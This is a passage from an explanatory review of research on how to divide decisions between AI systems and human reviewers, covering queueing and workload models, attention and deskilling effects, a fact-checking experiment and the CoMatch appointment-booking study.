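Lykouris and Weng compare each rule with an ideal plan that has the same reviewers but no waiting. The extra loss from using only the classifier or only reviewers can grow in proportion to how long posts last. Under BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts last four times as long, the extra loss roughly doubles at most. They also prove that no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can avoid square-root growth in every setting. In their simulations, staffing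 alternated between nine reviewers and two, and BACID stayed close to the ideal plan. A policy that knew the arrival rates and staffing but ignored the actual queue did much worse.

BACID also differs from the common practice of reviewing borderline posts. If posts of one type are all slightly harmful, the classifier can remove them with little loss. Another type may be harmful on average but include some very valuable posts, which a reviewer can save. The value of r captures this difference, which is lost in the average harm.

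Reviews have further value when the classifier learns from them. In another example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the classifier starts with no information about videos and keeps them all. Once it has learned to remove videos, it will be right about 95% of them, so reviewing any one video adds little. But it needs some reviewed videos to learn this, and those reviews improve its decision on every later video.

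A rule that counts only a review's effect on the post itself can miss this benefit completely. In this example, text posts have much longer lifetimes than videos, so the rule keeps more of them queued. The reviewer always works on the longer queue, and in a simulation of 100,000 periods she never saw a video. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for types of post on which the classifier's predictions are uncertain. The reviewer takes from it first, but it holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up all her capacity. The benefit of learning comes later, so a utility curve measured over a single day would leave it out and make the best human share look too small.

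The system designed by Saketos and colleagues has a similar problem, because it learns a language model's accuracy only from the questions it defers to experts. It therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, so it defers more questions at first and gathers the evidence it needs.

The system defers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the future cost of a longer queue, the same comparison that Wang and Rachev make. Here the threshold applies to the language model's chance of being right, so it falls as the backlog grows. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. By the paper's formulas, the system should defer to an idle expert only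 if the language model's chance of being right is below about 69%. If seven questions are waiting, that chance has to be below about 9%.

Saketos and colleagues measure *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policy given the model's accuracy from the start. If the accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root, so a hundred times as many questions produce about ten times the total regret, or about a tenth as much per question. They prove that no other method can improve much on these rates.

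The experiments used two small Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The confidence score was the level of agreement among 20 answers to the same question. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that assumed the score was accurate had 20 to 65 times as much regret on these questions as the best learning method, a less cautious variant of the pessimistic method. On the mathematics problems, where the score was more informative, trusting it worked about as well as the standard pessimistic method over 100,000 questions. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when reviews could be delayed.

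All of these models assume that reviewers are always right, so only waiting and the cost of reviews can make deferral harmful. Wang and Rachev suggest adding fatigue as a next step. With fatigue included, a long queue would make human decisions worse as well as later, so the best share of decisions to leave to people would be even lower.

### Fixed shares and hard limits

Many organizations decide in advance how much work each person gets, without assigning a value to delay. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) considers fixed long-run shares, such as 90% of cases for a machine and 10% for a person. The best rule sets a fixed penalty for each decider, subtracts it from that decider's expected accuracy on a case, and gives the case to the one with the highest result. The penalty is also a shadow price, but it reflects competition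 for a limited share of cases rather than delay.

The right amounts are unknown at the start, so the system estimates them with a running count for each decider. If a person's share is 10%, her count goes up by 0.9 when she gets a case and down by 0.1 when she doesn't, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of this count from her expected accuracy. If the multiple is 0.05, three cases in a row lower her score by 0.135, so she will get a fourth only if she is expected to be much more accurate on it than the machine. Wu and colleagues call this count a virtual queue, although no cases wait in it. The method keeps her average share close to 10%, but she may still get several cases in quick succession.

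A stricter approach is to set a hard limit on each person's workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that assigns possible fraud cases in batches, such as a day's work, and gives each analyst a set number of cases. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and another estimates the same for the machine. Training gives more weight to costly errors. A solver then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the highest expected number of correct decisions.

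Assigning a whole batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than giving each case in turn to the best person available. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana would be right on the first case with probability .95 and on the second with probability .90, while Ben's probabilities are .90 and .60. Assigning the cases in order gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises the expected number to 1.80.

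Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts and a classifier on bank account applications that a screening program had flagged as possible fraud. DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by an average of 8.4%. In one typical scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057, the total per 100 flagged applications was 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with a rival method that assigned cases one at a time, and 3.40 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF clearly beat the rival in five of six scenarios. The two methods also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from planning the whole batch.

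These tests give no evidence about the best share of decisions to leave to people, because people decided about 90% of the flagged applications in every test. Each analyst and the classifier had to take about a tenth of them, whether or not giving the classifier more would have improved the results.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for testing this kind of system under a wider range of staffing conditions. It contains 300 test scenarios and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. The scenarios vary the largest fraction of each batch that can go to people, whether all analysts have the same limit, how many are absent and which types of analyst are on the team. A system trained for one team can therefore be tested with a different one, as can happen from one day to the next in a real office.

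In both DeCCaF's tests and FiFAR, an analyst's chance of error depends on the application and may depend on a score from the screening program, but not on how many cases she has that day. If her limit is 100, she is as accurate with 100 cases as with ten, and she cannot take a 101st. Real analysts may become less accurate well before they reach their limit. A hard limit is a reasonable safeguard if someone has measured the load at which quality starts to fall and set the limit below it. If the limit is too high, the assignment calculation will not show it.

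A daily limit can also hide delay. The reviewer who handles 20 cases an hour can decide 160 in an eight-hour day, but if 160 cases arrive at random through the day, her queue never settles. Even if she starts with an empty queue, about 14 cases will be left on average when she goes home. A limit of 120 corresponds to the 15% share, at which cases take about 12 minutes, including the wait.

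## How the mix of cases changes human effort and skill

When people decide a larger share of cases, they usually see different kinds of cases as well as more of them. If a system defers its least certain cases first, people get hard cases when their share is small, and routine ones too as it grows. This mix may affect how carefully people look at each case and, over months, whether they gain or lose skill. The quality of their decisions can therefore change even if each person's workload stays the same. In the ordering effect, by contrast, a person's accuracy on each case stays fixed.

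### Attention as a cost

*Rational inattention* is an economic theory in which people give something their attention only when the expected benefit justifies the effort. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a person choosing among many possible answers might check a few and ignore the rest.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply the theory to someone who receives information from a machine. Suppose she has to answer yes or no, a right answer is worth 1, and before looking at the case she thinks "yes" has probability p. She chooses how closely to look so as to maximize

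P(right) − λ × (entropy before looking − entropy after looking).

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is highest when both answers are equally likely and zero when she is certain. The price of attention, λ, is higher if she is hurried or doing several things at once. Her best plan is to look until one answer has probability

q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/λ)),

and not to look at all if she is already that sure. Her accuracy is therefore p, 1 − p or q, whichever is largest.

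Boyacı and colleagues assume that the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and that reading it takes no effort. They prove that this information always improves overall accuracy but can increase one kind of error, such as false positives. It can also increase mental effort, and does so when the person is most constrained.

All three can happen together. In one example, 90 of 600 cases are positive, and a hurried reviewer has a q of .80. Each case has a .85 probability of being negative, so she answers "no" every time without looking. She gets 510 right and misses all 90 positives. Then a machine correctly rules out 300 of the negatives. Of the remaining 300 cases, 30% are positive, so looking is now worth the effort. She marks 50 cases as positive, 40 of them correctly, and misses the other 50 positives. Together they get 540 right, but she works harder and makes ten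 false positives, up from none.

A less hurried reviewer with a q of .95 would have looked at all 600 cases anyway. The machine raises her accuracy from 95% to 97.5% and reduces her total effort by about 8%.

The result is the same if the machine decides the 300 clear negatives and defers the rest, provided the reviewer knows this. The hurried reviewer finds 40 positives in the 300 cases that the machine defers, but she would find none in the same number of cases chosen at random.

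### When people stop checking

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice can make a rationally inattentive person's decisions worse on average when there are three or more possible states of the world, but not when there are only two.

In one example, a patient has a mild condition (probability 0.3, treatment worth 1), a condition that treatment makes worse (probability 0.6, treatment worth −3), or a severe condition (probability 0.1, treatment worth 3). No treatment is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor runs tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. She then learns from a machine whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, the condition that treatment makes worse is twice as likely as the mild one, so she stops testing and treats none of these patients. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300,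 because she no longer finds the mild cases that treatment would help.

The doctor herself is better off with the advice, because the value after subtracting the effort of her tests rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether the advice did harm therefore depends on whether we count her effort.

Deferral can have the same effect as this advice. Suppose the machine treats the severe cases itself and defers the other 90% to the doctor. She knows that none of them is severe, so she runs no tests and treats nobody. The total is 0.300, the same as if the machine treated only the severe cases and deferred none. Giving her every case without the machine's information would be better, with a total of 0.364.

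Chen and colleagues also show that as advice becomes more informative, the quality of decisions can fall before it rises, because weak advice may stop people checking without being good enough to replace their checks. With the entropy cost used above, this can't happen when people must pick the right category and every category matters equally.

### Measuring the response: V(x)

Agarwal and colleagues, in the fact-checking study introduced earlier, measured how people respond instead of assuming a theory of attention. They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated machine score of x. The rule is to defer a statement when this is at least as high as the machine's own accuracy:

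V(x) ≥ max{x, 1 − x}.

The first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, estimated V. Each of 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements drawn from a database of about 42,000, of which 65.4% were true. They saw GPT-4o's score for each statement, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer, with a chance of a further prize. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the machine alone. Despite these similar averages, the results differed greatly between kinds of statement.

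| Machine's score x | Machine's accuracy | Person's accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| .24 | 76% | 73% |
| .50 | 50% | 62% |
| .57 | 57% | 64% |
| .65 | 65% | 67% |
| .81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the machine on statements with scores between .33 and .69, and worse on the others. The best policy is therefore to automate the others and leave statements in that range to people.

The second stage, in September 2024, tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. If a policy automated some statements, participants saw only the rest, and Agarwal and colleagues combined the human and machine results into one figure.

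| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident scores; people decide the rest and see the scores | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident scores; people decide the rest without scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

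Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, and the two policies with automation came first, as predicted. But together the errors were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.01), partly because the second group was slightly less accurate in general. The largest error was for people working without scores, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the machine are also somewhat easier for people.

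The experiment also shows that people's accuracy on a statement depends on what they know about the group it comes from. People who knew only that 65% of all statements were true classified the low-scoring ones correctly 61% of the time. Accuracy on this group was 73% when people learned from a rounded score that only 24% of such statements were true. For high-scoring statements, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%.

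A planner who measures human accuracy while people decide every case can therefore misjudge how accurate they will be when they decide only some. For example, suppose a system automates only the statements that look true, those with scores above .58, and people know this. If their accuracy on the remaining statements did not change, it would be 61.2%. V predicts 65.3%, because people would be more inclined to answer "false". Nobody has tested this policy.

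### How much effort people withdraw

When participants decided every statement, seeing the machine's scores reduced their average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which they clicked the search link from 41.8% to 37.2%. They saved about seven seconds when the score was above .75, but only one second when it was between .25 and .75.

Rational inattention predicts this pattern, but it reduced accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate how often participants would have been right using only the information they found themselves. That figure fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements with scores below .25, and by only 0.1 points overall.

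Most of the shortfall at confident scores arose because participants trusted their own findings too much and often overruled the machine. Rational inattention would not explain this, since a rationally inattentive person could simply follow the machine's score and never do worse than it. Statements that participants reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while giving the machine's scores their proper weight would have added only 0.1.

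Hiding confident scores might help if lost effort were the main problem. But if people look carefully and then trust themselves too much, taking the confident cases away from them works better, and the results above favor doing that.

### What happens when the machine improves

Agarwal and colleagues predicted the best human share for a newer model without new participants, by keeping V and replacing the machine's scores on 5,000 statements.

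| Machine | Machine alone | People decide everything and see the scores | Best policy | Human share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to state a probability | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

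The best human share falls from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this overstates the effect of the better model. GPT-4o's scores came from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to state a number. Asking GPT-4o for a number lowers the best human share to 33.2%, even though it makes the model less accurate. When both models state a number and neither searches the web, the best human share falls from 33.2% to 14.2%.

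The gain from human decisions shrinks even more than the share of statements left to people when GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaces GPT-4o. Dividing the statements between people and the machine adds about 2.3 percentage points to the accuracy of GPT-4o alone in the experimental version, but only about 0.4 points to that of GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Most of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol defers have scores near the edge of the range, where people are hardly more accurate than the machine. At the experiment's average of 47 seconds per statement, people would spend about nine hours on the deferred statements to get 20 more of the 5,000 right, compared with about 30 hours to get 115 more right with GPT-4o.

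Requiring people to decide every case raises accuracy by 0.8 points over the machine alone with GPT-4o, but lowers it by 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search.

Errors in the database probably make GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it is. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which it disagreed with the database, and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If the same proportion held for all its apparent errors, the model would be wrong on about 5% of statements.

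### What V leaves out

The method assumes that V depends only on the score, so the curve is the same for every policy. Data from one experiment can then be used to predict the results of any policy, but the assumption rules out any effect of workload on V. In the second stage, people judged eight statements under each policy, whether the machine handled more than half of the statements or none, so their workload was no lighter when the human share was smaller.

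If an office kept the same staff but had people decide 45.5% of the statements instead of all of them, they would have more than twice as long for each one. If the extra time made them more accurate, V would rise and the best share would be larger than the one estimated. If the office cut its staff in proportion, load would stay the same and the original estimate could stand. To cover both situations, a planner would need a curve V(x, b) for each load, much like the error rates that Kaza and colleagues measured on the radar task.

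Participants in the experiment showed little sign of fatigue. They became faster as the session went on, and their accuracy changed little over as many as 40 statements. But they worked at their own pace, so the experiment didn't test how they would do under a deadline.

V may also fail to carry over when people and machines use the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers people who treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know. A doctor who sees a worrying blood test, then gets advice from a machine that used the same test, may count the evidence twice. If the overlap in evidence is moderate, advice from a weak machine makes her decisions worse, while advice from a stronger one improves them. If the overlap is large, it is never best for the machine to advise her. As the machine improves, the best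 arrangement switches directly from the doctor deciding alone to the machine deciding alone.

The overlap was probably small in the fact-checking experiment, where people could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't. People's own assessments correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). The overlap may be much larger when a radiologist and a program read the same X-ray.

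### Rare targets

People often miss what they are searching for if it seldom appears. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in a visual search task, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport security contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

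Rational inattention predicts the direction of this effect but overstates its size. Someone with a q of .93 would be right 93% of the time when half of the images contain a target. If only 1% contained one, she would start out 99% sure that each image was clear, so she would stop looking and miss every target, whereas Wolfe's participants still found 70% of them.

Rewards have some influence, as the theory suggests. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of images and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If so, people don't simply decide that looking isn't worth the effort, and paying them more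 may not be enough to keep their attention on the task.

The effect can favor either a small or a large human share, depending on which cases the machine keeps. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show disease. At the laboratory rates, people who read all the scans would miss 30 of the 100. If a machine correctly clears 9,800 healthy scans, people read only the remaining 2%. Half of those 200 scans show disease, and people would miss only seven.

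The opposite happens if the machine also takes the obvious positives. Suppose the machine safely clears 80,000 of 100,000 scans. Half of the remaining 20,000 show disease, and all but 100 of those 10,000 positives are obvious to both people and the machine. Assuming the laboratory miss rates apply to the 100 hard cases, people miss seven of them if they read all 20,000 scans. If the machine takes the 9,900 obvious positives, people read 10,100 scans, only about 1% of which show disease, and they miss 30 of the hard cases. Cutting the human share from 20% to about 10% therefore adds 23 missed cases.

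People might also miss some of the obvious cases, though, and the larger share would be worse if they missed more than 23 of the 9,900, or about 0.2%. It would be safer to let people read the obvious scans but keep the machine's decision on them.

Some experimental evidence supports mixing in more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told participants whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, so its value depends on how much harm the false alarms do.

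### Skill that fades

People who handle only a small share of cases may also get too little practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI program to help find polyps. They compared examinations done without the program before it became part of routine work with those done without it afterward.

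The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If about half of the examinations came from each period, then allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in remarks published by The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most.

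According to The Decoder, critics point out that the study was observational and covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in the patients or the doctors' workload, could also have contributed to the result. Less experienced doctors might lose more skill, or they might lose less because they have less to begin with.

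The study is also only indirect evidence about the human share. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies but did some of them with a program that marked possible polyps, and they may have come to rely on the marks. A person who receives fewer cases loses practice differently, and may still have to handle each one without help.

We can calculate how learning changes the utility curve if we assume a rate of learning. In the ten-case example, suppose the person's long-run accuracy is .70 plus .025 for each case she decides per batch, up to .85 at six cases.

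| b | Her accuracy | Total with practice effect | Total if her accuracy is always .85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .75 | 8.65 | 8.85 |
| 3 | .775 | 8.78 | 9.00 |
| 4 | .80 | 8.85 | 9.05 |
| 5 | .825 | 8.93 | 9.05 |
| 6 | .85 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 7 | .85 | 8.90 | 8.90 |

When practice improves her accuracy, the best number of cases to give her is six instead of four or five, even though the machine is right on the sixth case 90% of the time and she is right only 85%. Giving her that case loses .05, but the extra practice raises her accuracy on the other five by .025 each, a gain of .125. Practice therefore has the opposite effect to load. If her accuracy without practice were below the machine's even on its hardest cases, giving her a small share of cases would do worse than full automation, but giving her a moderate share might do better.

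A planner who starts by giving the person a small share of cases may never discover this. When the person decides three cases, her accuracy is 77.5%, while the machine is right on the fourth case 80% of the time. Based on these records, the planner would leave the fourth case to the machine, so the person would never get the practice that would improve her accuracy. A short trial of a larger share won't help either if skill takes months to return.

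Better machines make this problem more likely because they reduce the best share of decisions to leave to people and leave less benefit to lose if human skill declines. In the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, people add 0.4 points to accuracy by deciding 13.9% of the statements, so they are only about three points more accurate than the machine on those statements. A fall of that size in their accuracy would cancel the gain.

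## A matching experiment in which value peaked at 18 of 20 decisions

Much of the evidence for a falling utility curve comes from models, simulated experts or calculations based on measured error rates. The appointment study mentioned at the start used real people. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues built a system called CoMatch, which books some patients into appointments itself and leaves the rest to a person. The total value rose as people made more of the 20 bookings, peaked at 18, and then fell. The researchers suggest that more than 18 decisions may exceed people's cognitive capacity, but several simpler explanations also fit the data.

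### Booking 20 patients into 20 places

A fictional hospital has 20 patients and ten half-day slots, from Monday morning to Friday afternoon, with two places in each. Every patient needs one place, and their chance of turning up depends on the slot. The aim is for as many patients as possible to attend.

This is a *matching problem*, in which the best choice for one patient depends on which places the others get. Suppose there is one place on Monday and one on Tuesday. Mira would attend with probability .90 on Monday and .80 on Tuesday. Tom's probabilities are .70 and .10. Giving Mira her better day leaves Tom with Tuesday, for an expected attendance of 1.0. Giving Monday to Tom and Tuesday to Mira raises it to 1.5.

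For a given human share b, CoMatch books 20 − b patients, choosing the bookings with the highest sum of confidence scores that don't overfill any slot. A standard linear programming solver can do this quickly. Such a solver could split a patient between two slots, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution that splits nobody. The person then books the other b patients into the b places that remain.

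The algorithm's bookings can limit the person's choices. If b = 1 in the example with Mira and Tom, CoMatch makes the booking with the highest score, Mira on Monday. The person can then only give Tom the place on Tuesday, so the total is 1.0. If either the algorithm or a careful person made both bookings, the total would be 1.5. The curve therefore dips in the middle even though the scores are right and the person makes no mistake. The earlier proof that the best curve is concave doesn't apply here because the cases aren't independent. Leaving one with the machine also uses up a place, which affects the others.

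### What the algorithm and the people could see

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues generated the patients by computer. Each patient has one of three types and a number D between 0 and 1. The algorithm is given the type but not D. A patient with a higher D is more likely to attend, whatever the slot, but D makes a big difference in some slots and little in others. The chance of attending is the D-quantile of a beta distribution chosen for the patient's type and the slot. The algorithm's score for a patient in a slot is the average chance of attending that slot among all patients of the same type.

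The table shows two slots for patients of the first type, calculated from the published settings.

| Slot | Algorithm's score | True chance if D = .2 | True chance if D = .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | .40 | .003 | .93 |
| Monday afternoon | .50 | .43 | .57 |

If these were the only slots, the algorithm would book both patients for Monday afternoon, and an average of 1.00 patients would attend. Someone who knew the true chances would move the patient with the higher D to the morning, which would raise the average to 1.36.

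The algorithm's scores are calibrated, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe them as inaccurate. Its weakness is that it can't tell patients of the same type apart. In a typical group of 20 patients, with four, nine and seven of the three types, about 11 would attend if the algorithm made all the bookings itself, compared with just under nine if the bookings were random.

The people in the experiment saw the true chances as colors instead of numbers. The screen showed a grid with a row for each patient and a column for each slot, and darker green meant a better chance. This gave them better information than the algorithm had, though they had to judge the shades by eye.

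### The experiment

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recruited 856 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and excluded 56 who failed an attention check. The remaining 800 each did eight tasks, for a total of 6,400. The human share, b, ranged from 5 to 20, because tasks with four patients or fewer had proved trivial. Each participant got either all the even values of b or all the odd ones, in random order, so practice and tiredness should have affected large and small tasks about equally. The reported total of 80,000 bookings implies that the two groups were the same size, which means 400 people did a task at each value of b.

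Participants didn't see the bookings that the algorithm had already made. They could change their own bookings and watch the effect on a running score, but couldn't submit a task until they had placed all their patients. After two minutes the system took whatever they had done. This limit allowed 24 seconds per patient at b = 5, but only 6.7 at b = 18 and 6 at b = 20. In a pilot with a limit of 90 seconds, many people failed to finish, especially on the larger tasks, so the researchers added 30 seconds.

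Every participant earned £2, and the 4% with the best average results received another £8. In the main analysis, if a participant left any patients unassigned, the researchers assigned them to the remaining places at random.

### A bandit that searches for the best share

The simplest way to find the best b would be to average the results at each value, but CoMatch is meant to find it while in use. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treated the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, an algorithm picks one option and observes only that option's reward. It has to try every option often enough to learn which is best without wasting too many rounds on bad ones.

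They used a well-known method called UCB1. In every round, it picks the b with the highest value of

μ(b) + √(2 ln T / ν(b)),

where μ(b) is the average reward so far at b, ν(b) is the number of times it has tried b, and T is the planned number of rounds. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the method tries that value more often. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, calls this approach "optimism under uncertainty", since it judges each option by the best it could plausibly be.

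For example, suppose T is 2,000 and the reward is the fraction of the 20 patients expected to attend. If b = 18 has averaged .60 over 100 tries and b = 20 has averaged .58 over 25, their bonuses are .39 and .78, and their totals are .99 and 1.36. UCB1 therefore tries b = 20 next, although its average is lower.

This search reused decisions that participants had already made. In each round, the program drew a stored task at the chosen b, took one participant's answer to it, and added up the true attendance chances for all 20 patients. The researchers ran 2,000 rounds and repeated the search 100 times.

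UCB1's regret, the loss compared with using the best option from the start, is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. This makes UCB1 a sensible choice for a hospital that has to treat patients while it learns.

The guarantee is not very informative for 2,000 rounds, however. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, as in the example. If 2,000 rounds were spread evenly over 16 values of b, each bonus would still be .35, or seven patients out of 20, so differences of a fraction of a patient would hardly influence the search. The version that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues print counts whole patients, so the bonus is only about a third of a patient. This makes the search much more selective, but the textbook guarantee no longer applies directly.

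### The peak and the skill groups

People making all the bookings did better than the algorithm making all of them. The total value rose as people made more of the bookings, peaked when they made 18 of the 20 (b = 18), and then began to fall. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that giving people more decisions than this "may surpass their cognitive capacity".

They also ranked participants by average results, divided them into three groups and searched for the best b for each group. They did this once with unfinished patients booked at random and once with those patients left out.

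| Group | Participants | Best b, unfinished patients booked at random | Best b, unfinished patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 160 | 15 | 15 |
| Bottom 40% | 320 | 18 | 10 |

With random bookings, the best share is higher for the bottom group than for the middle one, although we would expect less skilled groups to have a lower one. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the bottom group did poorly at every b above 10. No value in that range was reliably better than the others, so there was little reason to prefer 18, the value the search returned.

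Unfinished patients add nothing to the total if they are left out. Booking one at random adds about .44 of an attendance on average under the published settings, though the places still open at the end of a task may be worse than average. Leaving these patients out instead of booking them at random moves the bottom group's best share from 90% of the bookings to 50%. The bottom group working without the algorithm did slightly better than the algorithm alone when unfinished patients were booked at random, but much worse when those patients were left out.

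### Three ways to get a peak at 18

A person who always found the best arrangement would do at least as well at b = 20 as at b = 18, because with all 20 patients and all 20 places she could make the same bookings as the algorithm or better ones. If the true curve falls after 18, people must be making mistakes or leaving patients unplaced. Otherwise, the observed fall is sampling error.

We can separate these possibilities by writing the average total as

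U(b) = O(b) − J(b) − L(b).

O(b) is the highest total anyone could reach after the algorithm has made its bookings. J(b) is how far the total falls below O(b) when people's finished bookings are kept and the patients they leave unplaced are placed in the best possible way. L(b) is the further loss from placing those patients at random instead. Since O(20) is at least as high as every other O(b), the total can fall from b = 18 to b = 20 only if J and L together grow by more than O does.

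The next table uses invented numbers to show how three different causes could each produce a peak at 18.

| b | Best possible total, O(b) | Total with constant error | Total with unfinished patients | Total with harder judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.70 | 11.90 | 12.70 | 12.38 |
| 18 | 12.94 | 12.04 | 12.89 | 12.58 |
| 20 | 13.00 | 12.00 | 12.75 | 12.20 |

In the constant-error column, each human booking loses .05 of an attendance, however many bookings people make. In the next column, people book perfectly but run out of time, which loses .05 at b = 18 and .25 at b = 20. In the last column, people finish every booking, but the loss per booking rises from .02 to .04 when they have 20 patients. Only this last column shows judgement getting worse under a heavier load.

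A constant error is a more plausible explanation than it may sound, because we can work out which bookings the algorithm makes at b = 18. Its highest score for any patient and slot is .71, for patients of the third type on Tuesday afternoon. A group of 20 random patients will almost always include at least two of them. The comparison between 18 and 20 is therefore about whether the algorithm or the person should fill the two places on Tuesday afternoon.

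The algorithm picks arbitrarily among patients of the third type, but even a poor pick does little harm to that patient. A patient with a D of .9 would attend with probability .99 on Thursday morning and .91 on Tuesday afternoon, a loss of .08. Choosing that patient may also keep someone else out of a slot that suits them better. Still, people who make small mistakes at a steady rate might easily lose more on these two bookings than the algorithm does. The curve would then peak at 18 for the same reason as in the ordering effect, even if people were never overloaded.

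The number of patients left unplaced grew with b, as expected with less time per patient. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then excluded all tasks by participants who had often left more than one patient unplaced. Totals rose as they made this exclusion stricter. Among participants who completed every task, the total was close to the best possible even at b = 20. Including the other participants lowered totals most at large values of b.

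This result fits a time limit better than a limit on how many bookings people can think about at once, because the people who finished showed little sign of difficulty with 20 patients. But people who can place 20 patients in two minutes are probably also better at placing them well. Removing the other participants raised the totals at every b, including small tasks where few people would run out of time, which supports this suspicion. The participants who were removed might have made worse choices at b = 20 even with another minute.

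A larger matching task can be harder as well as longer. With two places in each slot, there are 190 times as many ways to book 20 patients into ten slots as to book 18 into nine. People don't compare all the arrangements, but more patients compete for each good place, and changing one booking may mean changing several others.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the number of patients is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a small task may be hard if the chances are so similar that people can't tell the colors apart. Mistakes between similar chances matter less than others, though. If a patient's chance is .62 in one slot and .60 in another, choosing the worse slot loses only .02, unless the patient takes a place that someone else needs.

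In their appendix, they argue that cognitive limits keep people from completing larger tasks in the time available. This is close to the unfinished-patients explanation, which is the best supported of the three. It also means that the peak at 18 may depend on the two-minute limit. In the pilot, an extra 30 seconds made a large difference to how many tasks people completed, so a third minute might well move the peak to 20.

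### How certain is the peak?

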